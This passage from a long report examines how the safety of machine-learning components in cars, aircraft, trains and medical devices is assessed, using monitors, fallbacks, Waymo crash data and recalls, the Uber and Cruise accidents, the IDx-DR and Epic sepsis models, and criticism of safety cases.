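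Zimmermann and colleagues did much better with a monitor trained specifically to predict missed people. It compares values inside the pedestrian detector with those from DINO, a general-purpose image model. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in all the photographs, but 84.5 percent of those in photographs that the monitor accepted, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On drawings, paintings, tattoos, bad weather and other new conditions, the share of people found rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 percent on average. They claim 85 percent for these conditions too in their conclusion, but their results contradict this. In bad weather, the condition that matters most for a car, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

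Robots have similar problems. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares how well five detectors of unfamiliar inputs predict when a robot will fail at a task. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. Random guessing would score 0.50. None of these results supports a value of d near 0.99.

### Why a new object can look familiar

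Many detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training data, using the network's learned features (internal measurements). The National Academies committee calls deep learning "lazy" because training produces only the features needed for the task. A network trained to tell pedestrians from cars and bicycles can do so from a person's upright outline, without representing what is under their feet. Someone riding a Onewheel, an electric board that Dietterich uses as an example, would then have nearly the same features as someone walking. The detector would not flag the rider as unusual, and the car's software would predict that the rider will move at walking pace.

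Dietterich describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and showed it images from the other four. Training had pushed the six known classes outwards from the centre of the feature space. Most images from the new classes stayed near the centre, and others landed among the known classes. A detector that flags points far from everything else would therefore miss many of the new objects.

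*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to small weights. Suppose one feature responds to a wheel under the feet, and its value is 5 for the Onewheel rider and 0 for pedestrians. If the feature does little to separate the known classes, training may give it a weight of 0.01. The difference after weighting is then only 0.05, and the detector misses it. Rabinowitz and colleagues use the features both before and after weighting, and report clearly better detection of unknown classes. Their method can't help if the network never computed the feature.

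The usual remedy is to train on the most varied data possible, including artificial snow, rotations and noise. Dietterich hopes that a model trained this way would have the features to distinguish a Onewheel from every known object, even if its training data included no Onewheels. But he also says no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

### Testing monitors on future surprises

Critics can object that developers are using one learned component to check another, and that nobody can properly check the monitor in advance. The National Academies committee agrees with much of this. Its Finding 3-7 includes the untestable assumption that the training data vary in every important way, which matters particularly for detectors of novelty and of departures from the domain.

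Developers can partly check the detector by leaving a known kind of object, such as scooters, out of the training data and measuring how often the detector flags it. They can then repeat this with more kinds of object and extrapolate the trend. The result predicts future performance only if the omitted objects resemble the unexpected ones the system later encounters.

Testing a monitor only under changes its designers have already seen can make it look much more reliable than it is. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI coding agents wrote monitors for programs that play the video game Seaquest. Each agent first saw up to three recordings of its program failing, each after a different deliberate change. The monitors missed 4 percent of failures under changes the agents had seen and 19 percent under changes they hadn't, with false alarms in 1.3 percent of unchanged games. A test with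 only familiar changes would have understated the miss rate under unfamiliar ones by a factor of almost five, though results from a video game may not carry over to cars.

Departures from the domain are somewhat easier to test, because the domain is defined in writing and independent teams can collect examples of ways to leave it. For real surprises, the advice of Kläs and colleagues to install a detector but be wary of counting its effect in the calculation still applies.

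### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because errors are rare. Suppose the network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99 percent of the errors but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of right answers. In 100,000 images, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 91 percent of its alarms are false. At ten images a second, that is about 360 false alarms an hour. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable and would endanger the drivers behind it.

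Developers can require three images in a row to trigger an alarm before the car responds. This delays the response by 0.2 seconds, or 3 m at 50 km/h. If false alarms were independent, it would reduce them to about one every 28 hours. In practice, the improvement is smaller because whatever causes a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence also helps. The car could slow slightly after a weak alarm and brake hard only if the radar also detects a hazard.

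Winther and Fredriksen regard needless interventions mainly as a reliability problem, which usually requires less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. This is reasonable if the fallback is harmless, such as a railway signal that turns red, but not if it is emergency braking in traffic, which can itself kill somebody.

### Handing over to a person

Many systems use a human as the fallback. But people who have watched a reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention, and then need time to understand what is happening. If a driver takes five seconds to look up and take control, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m before the driver can act. The car in the earlier example had to start responding 18 m from the obstacle. Drivers also get less practice as the automation improves, and those who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore the warning.

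In the formula, f therefore depends heavily on how much warning the driver gets. A driver can be a good fallback when the car can give a warning 1 km before the end of its permitted area, which at 50 km/h leaves more than a minute. When a pedestrian steps into the road, f may be close to zero. The car also needs another fallback, such as stopping at the side of the road, in case the driver has fallen asleep. Developers who want credit for human takeover should therefore measure it with ordinary users behaving as they normally do, and separately for each amount of warning.

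### When the system cannot stop

Serban distinguishes systems that can reach a safe state immediately from those that have to keep operating after a fault. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying until it lands. Such systems commonly run three copies of a component and take a majority vote. This works against random hardware faults, but three copies of the same neural network will make the same mistake.

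A fallback is better if it uses a different method from the learned system. If a camera-based landing system loses the runway, the aircraft might continue with conventional radio guidance, or climb away and try again if it has enough fuel. These options must exist before the flight begins, which limits where the aircraft can use the learned system.

The time spent on the fallback also matters. Suppose the monitor switches to the fallback once in 1,000 flight hours, the flight then lasts another hour on average, and the fallback fails catastrophically once in 100,000 hours. That adds 10⁻³ × 1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ catastrophic failures per flight hour, ten times the limit for aircraft. If nine out of ten switches are false alarms, removing them would bring the rate down to 10⁻⁹. False alarms therefore make a system less safe if it can't stop and has to keep running on its fallback.

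### Safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen reply to many of these objections by arguing that developers should concentrate on using AI safely, which doesn't always require the AI itself to be safe. Their model is the nuclear power plant, where a separate trip system shuts down the reactor if conditions become dangerous, whatever the ordinary control system is doing.

If such a safety system already exists, engineers can add a learned controller to improve performance and keep the old controller as a backup. They then have the familiar task of showing that the additions can't interfere with the safety system, without having to prove anything about the inside of the neural network. Winther and Fredriksen say that the learned controller could even keep learning in operation, which EASA does not currently accept in aviation.

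A monitor that checks the learned component's outputs will reject any that break its rules, including some that are better than anything the old controller would do. Winther and Fredriksen note that monitoring the system's state instead leaves the component more freedom, because the monitor can wait until intervention is necessary.

Winther and Fredriksen's argument is strongest where conventional sensors can measure the danger, such as pressure in a tank, and weaker for cars. They suggest that cars could avoid collisions using radar or lidar with simple rules, and stay in lane by following a cable in the road. But somebody would have to lay the cables, and simple rules don't easily distinguish a child from a cardboard box. If the car brakes for both, it will brake needlessly. If it uses a neural network to tell them apart, that network is part of the safety function again. They acknowledge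 that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including autonomous driving.

If a car can reliably brake for any large object using radar alone, its camera network needs very high reliability only for the people and objects that the radar might miss.

### The outer loop

Monitors and fallbacks respond within seconds. The National Academies committee asks for a permanent loop of detecting new things and retraining (the "outer loop" in its Finding 3-3), which is much slower.

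The loop begins with a log of alarms, departures from the domain and near misses. Dietterich treats the numbers of anomalies and near misses as early warnings, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt. Some near misses are easy to record, such as extreme braking or passing too close to a cyclist. Others leave no obvious trace in the log, as when a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car passes at the required distance of 2 m. To find such cases, developers have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking, which Dietterich proposes as a research topic.

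A log that records only alarms leaves out the errors the monitor missed, so developers also need to examine near misses and a random sample of the images that raised no alarm. Otherwise they will keep improving the system on the problems the monitor already detects.

After a near miss, the developers diagnose the cause. If a self-driving car came too close to a Onewheel rider, its camera system may have missed the rider, or its planner may have assumed the rider was moving at walking pace. Training on more images would help the car detect riders but wouldn't correct the planner. Repairs range from retraining one component to redesigning the whole system. Dietterich suggests that the system could safely make a few changes by itself, such as adding a new danger zone to its path planner or preparing training data.

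After retraining, the new model and its monitor both need the tests and approval described earlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detecting a novelty can lead to retraining both the model and the detector, and to revising the safety case and the operational design domain. It also recommends monitoring whether the safety argument is still valid.

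Suppose the original case assumed that the monitor catches 99 percent of errors. Over six months, the developers collect a representative sample of 200 errors and find that the monitor missed 20. The best estimate of d is now 0.90, so with p at 10⁻³ and a perfect fallback, the remaining error rate is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵. If the case depended on a rate of 10⁻⁵, it no longer supports the system's use, even if nobody has been hurt.

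Developers should also update the figures for each situation separately. Herd and colleagues tested their method on labelled street images in place of field data. The detector found 65 percent of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate, but Herd and colleagues consider the result grounds for restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there first. The records of conditions also need to be accurate. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the detector's performance in fog looked better than it was.

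## What has been approved and how deployed systems have performed

Learned components drive taxis with nobody at the wheel and diagnose an eye disease without a doctor. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest public record. On city streets its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes.

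### How driverless taxis get permission

No US federal agency approves a car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. The states decide whether a car may run without a driver. In California, Waymo needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and, to carry paying passengers, from the Public Utilities Commission.

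In 2024 the commission let Waymo expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area, at speeds of up to 65 mph. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the commission refused a request from Los Angeles for a hearing on disputed facts. In approving the expansion, it cited Waymo's "attention to continuous evaluation and improvement" of its technology and safety practices. That reason concerns how the company works more than how often its cars fail. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News's *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

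Waymo owns and operates its cars, so no driver or private owner shares responsibility for their mistakes. It also uses a safety case to decide for itself whether each software release is safe enough. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check on that decision after the cars are in use.

### Waymo's crash rates

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's own researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer of these collisions involving an injury than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent).

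The company applies the same method to newer data on its website. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's figures imply that the first row is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A standard calculation for counts this small puts the true reduction between about 85 and 99 percent, and even the low end is a large improvement. Waymo's cars were also in far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 7 against an expected 93.

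The researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger vehicles. Police don't learn of roughly 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for them. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

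The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less than one might expect. Without it, the estimated reduction in Waymo's injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The adjustment for location is harder to assess and probably has a much bigger effect in San Francisco.

### Independent checks and criticism

In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published their own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They used Waymo's mileage but made the crashes comparable in a different way. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after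 each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and the researchers' reading of the crash descriptions was subjective. However, they counted every uncertain case against Waymo and did not adjust for crashes that people don't report to the police.

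The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate of only 1.27. Unreported crashes can explain only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since their IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busiest parts of the city. Measured against the IIHS figure, adjusted upward for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be about 64 percent instead of 90. The IIHS benchmark is probably too low for a car that works mainly downtown, so the true reduction may lie between these two figures, but Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark.

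Some of the more detailed results are much weaker. In the IIHS data, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 percent lower to almost four times as high. Fifty million miles was too little driving to compare the two rates with any precision. Waymo's newer data are more informative, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists against an expected 65.

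Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

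A more basic criticism is that human drivers set far too low a bar, as Streetsblog USA (2026) puts it in its headline on the IIHS study. Human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the human average doesn't make a car safe. It might be fairer to compare robotaxis with sober professional drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. The human average is still the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes in a city overall, as long as they replace ordinary driving and don't add much traffic.

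Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than new human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. This comparison answers part of the criticism about the benchmark, though Waymo took part in the study.

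All of these rates are for one company, Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues found no other operator that releases enough data to calculate a rate. To include other operators, researchers have to compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. That comparison cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

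### Deaths

Waymo's mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation for deaths, but that figure assumes no deaths and no changes to the software. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result and doesn't publish deaths separately.

In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had roughly six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which the company couldn't obtain a police report. At the human rate, the chance of no fatal crashes would be only 0.25 percent, so a record of none would be strong evidence of fewer deaths. The chance of three or fewer would be 15 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. The published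 figures therefore don't yet establish a reduction in deaths, though the large drop in serious injuries makes one likely.

### What the mileage leaves out

Field data are the most direct evidence about a deployed system because they involve no simulator and no guess about how often each situation occurs. But they arrive only after the public has taken the risk, and they describe only the conditions in which the system has operated. Waymo's crash comparison, for example, covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas that get little or no snow. It leaves out freeways because the company's cars have driven too few miles on them.

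The record also pools many versions of the software. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The cars may have improved, but the earlier year had only 16 crashes, so the difference could easily be chance. Data from a few weeks would therefore be too sparse to measure the crash rate of a version that runs only that long.

### Waymo's recalls and investigations

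For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo issued one in May 2025 for about 1,200 cars after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Five more followed between December 2025 and November 2026:

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded roads |
| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Entering freeway construction zones |
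| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals |

In at least two cases the first repair didn't solve the problem. Waymo had installed its school-bus update by November 2025, but violations continued, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, noting that most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That count alone doesn't show whether the cars improved, because the fleet had grown and had driven for about a year since the update.

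In April and May 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed freeway ramps, and seven in the San Francisco area entered freeway lanes under construction. Waymo paused its freeway service. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cause was partly a failure to recognise the zones and partly "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better recognition alone would not have fixed the second fault, which was in how the car weighed one danger against another.

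Waymo resumed freeway driving in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

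The floods show how much safety depends on limiting where a system operates. Limits on driving in floods work only if somebody knows which streets are under water. On 20 April an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but didn't stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo changed its weather restrictions and maps the same day. In May the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

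In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, have also opened inquiries into this crash.

None of this contradicts Waymo's low crash rates. The company reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction-zone incidents, and its published comparison excludes freeways anyway. But a car that drives at speed through a site where people are working is a serious hazard even if it misses all of them, and crash statistics don't include that hazard unless there is a crash.

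### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs what the software did.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then some 110 m away, travelling at about 44 mph, and hard braking could have stopped it in less than 30 m. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless emergency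 stops.

All three conditions of the usual safety argument had failed. Uber's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, a gap in coverage on an ordinary street. Control was also weak. The NTSB found that Uber's automated driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan, and the company had recently cut the test crew from two people to one.

The safeguards during operation were even worse. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The safety driver, who was the last safeguard, was watching a video on her phone.

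The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This division of responsibility is hard to defend, because Uber designed a system in which one person's attention was the only remaining safeguard.

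### The Cruise dragging accident

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. According to their report of January 2024, the software misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side, so it pulled over to clear the lane, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software was no longer tracking her as a person.

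Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor scrape. Here it caused further injury because the developers had not made sure that the car would first locate the person it had hit. The earlier formula for monitors and fallbacks leaves out this kind of harm. There was also a gap in coverage. A pedestrian is rarely thrown by another car, but any list of situations that can follow a collision should include a person under the vehicle.

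Cruise also failed to report the incident properly. Its staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they relied on a video to show it and didn't mention it themselves. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars and later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

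If a company leaves the worst part of an accident out of its reports, regulators and researchers will underestimate the danger. In this case, the company left out the behaviour that the software team needed to change.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device to make a diagnosis by itself using machine learning. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another screening in a year, or rejects the pictures as too poor to judge.

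*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The researchers froze the software before the trial, and an independent reading centre established the correct diagnoses from more detailed images of the same eyes. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, and the company paid for the trial.

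The device detected 87.2 percent of the patients with more than mild disease, above the target of 85 percent, and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, above the target of 82.5 percent. The confidence interval for detection runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true rate could be somewhat below the target. The software could judge 96 percent of patients' images.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device would find about 87 of them and also refer about 84 healthy people, so roughly half its referrals would be unnecessary. That is acceptable for screening, because an unnecessary referral means a visit to a specialist. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should return in a year. If misses were independent, only 1.6 percent of sick patients would be missed both times. The true share is probably higher, since whatever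 hid the damage the first time may hide it again.

IDx-DR fits the standard safety argument unusually well. The FDA limited its use to a particular camera and to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The developers tested the version they sold, the software checks the quality of each image, and a specialist is available as a fallback. Responsibility is also clearer than for most medical software, because Abràmoff has said his company accepts liability for the device's errors.

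Routine use will reveal less about the cases the device misses than the trial did, because patients with a negative result normally don't see a specialist. A missed case goes unnoticed until the disease gets worse or a later screening finds it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals used it without FDA authorisation because Epic supplied it as support for clinicians, who remained responsible for their decisions.

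*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and Epic had reported between 76 and 83 percent.

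At the alarm threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 percent. It raised alarms in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those alarms were for patients who had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

Epic's figures differed from these results partly because the two groups counted different things. A model can look accurate if it gets credit for warnings that arrive after a doctor has ordered tests or antibiotics, since those orders are signs that the doctor already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), measured this effect. The model scored 87 percent over the whole hospital stay and 62 percent before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have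 been most useful, it scored 53 percent, which is close to guessing.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. The same year, the FDA published guidance under which software that gives time-critical warnings of sepsis counts as a medical device. Both changes were sensible, but they came after hospitals had used the model for years. When those hospitals switched it on, no independent test on this scale had been published. A hospital that trains the model on its own patients also has to test it on them, because good results elsewhere came from a differently trained model.

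### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had more recalls.

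Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which often requires no new trial on patients. The recall study is a reason to ask for a trial, but it doesn't prove that missing trials cause recalls, because manufacturers that skip trials may differ in other ways.

Recalls are also a poor measure of how often the learned component makes mistakes. A maker may recall a scanner because of a fault in conventional software. If a device misses one tumour in ten, hospitals may never connect the misses with the device, in which case there will be no recall. The 890 devices without a recall therefore include some that work well and some that nobody has checked closely.

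### Aircraft

EASA expected to certify a machine-learning traffic-detection system in 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Such a system uses cameras to find other aircraft and points them out to the pilot, who remains responsible for avoiding them. PilotEye, from Daedalean and Avidyne, is a well-known example.

This is a cautious first use because a miss alone shouldn't be catastrophic. If the network misses an aircraft, the pilot can still look out of the window or rely on conventional traffic warnings. But pilots who get used to good warnings may look out less, much as the operator in Tempe did, so applicants will need evidence about both how many aircraft the system finds and how pilots behave with it.

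Even if EASA approves the system, more critical functions won't become approvable as a result, because the draft industry standard doesn't cover anything more critical than level C. Aviation also has no field record for learned components comparable to Waymo's, so applicants can't use past performance to make up for gaps in their tests and proofs.

### Trains

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades without machine learning. They run on closed tracks, often with doors along the platform edge, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. In Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains over hundreds of kilometres of remote track. In both cases, engineers reduced the need to recognise obstacles by controlling what can get onto the line.

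A driverless train on an ordinary railway would need to recognise obstacles, because the line has level crossings, unfenced stretches and trees that fall in storms. Developers are using neural networks for this, but the work is still mainly in research and trials. In Germany, the safe.trAIn project, led by Siemens, studied how to build a safety case for obstacle detection based on machine learning on regional trains.

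The main difficulty is detecting a person far enough away for the train to stop. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop from 160 km/h, and at that distance a person occupies very few pixels in most cameras. A human driver often can't stop in time either. It is therefore hard to decide what the system must achieve, because a system that only matched the driver might prevent few collisions, while one that braked for every doubtful shape would disrupt the whole line.

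Railways also have little suitable data. Engineers can film thousands of hours of track without recording anyone lying on it, and they can't stage such scenes in front of a moving train. Depots are a more promising place to start because trains move slowly there. At 25 km/h, a train with the same brakes needs only about 35 m to stop.

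## Objections to safety cases as a basis for approval

Some critics would object to relying on a safety case, as Waymo does for its software releases, even if every test result in it were accurate. They doubt that people who set out to show a system is safe will notice evidence that it isn't, and they question who gets to decide what "safe enough" means.

### Looking for support

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she treats a safety case as an argument that a system is safe. She warns that writing one invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and explain away the rest.

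A safety case usually requires only evidence that a system is safe, so it can leave out failures that someone trying to show danger would find. Suppose two engineers test the same pedestrian detector and report their results honestly. The first has to show that it is safe, tests it on adults in daylight and finds a miss rate of 0.1 percent. The second has to show that it is dangerous, tests it on road workers at dusk and finds a miss rate of 10 percent.

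SMIRK may be a small example of this. Its developers concluded that it met every requirement, but they had given two different limits on repeated misses, and it met only the looser one. This could be just a mistake, but they would probably have noticed a mistake that made the system fail.

Leveson also rejects the aim of safety cases. On a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that their goal is to design safe systems, and that showing afterwards that a system is safe is at best an add-on. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

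### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's independent inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

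*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was written and approved. The manufacturers wrote it without involving anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, and very few of those people knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, had no proper solution. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

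Haddon-Cave thinks the format made this easier. The top box of a Goal Structuring Notation diagram contains the claim that the system is safe, and the writers then fill in whatever supports it. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation's own staff write them, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

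The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can create false confidence, but one accident can't show how often this happens or how much bias contributed. Haddon-Cave lists seven causes going back to the 1960s, including poor design, an ageing aircraft and budget cuts. *Probative Blindness* names the general problem of safety work that raises people's confidence more than their knowledge of real problems justifies.

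### Whether fixed rules would do better

Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe specific tasks. In a 2014 discussion on the same mailing list, she preferred the approach of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires tasks such as hazard analysis. She contrasted this with a new air traffic control standard that set goals instead. Many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had reviewed that standard, yet she and her colleagues easily found important cases missing from its supporting analysis. She concluded that review can't make up for inadequate methods of analysis.

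Others in the discussion replied that bias affects every kind of regulation. One contributor, who had worked on a three-year rail project, agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias but said it was just as common outside safety cases. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, doubted that the psychological research on confirmation bias applied to system safety as widely as people had suggested.

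Britain adopted safety cases partly because fixed rules had failed. Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that a British committee in the 1970s found that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Slow rulemaking is a particular problem for machine learning, where the detailed aviation rules are still drafts. Regulators can also combine rules with safety cases by prescribing certain tests and requiring an argument that those tests are enough.

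### Starting from doubts

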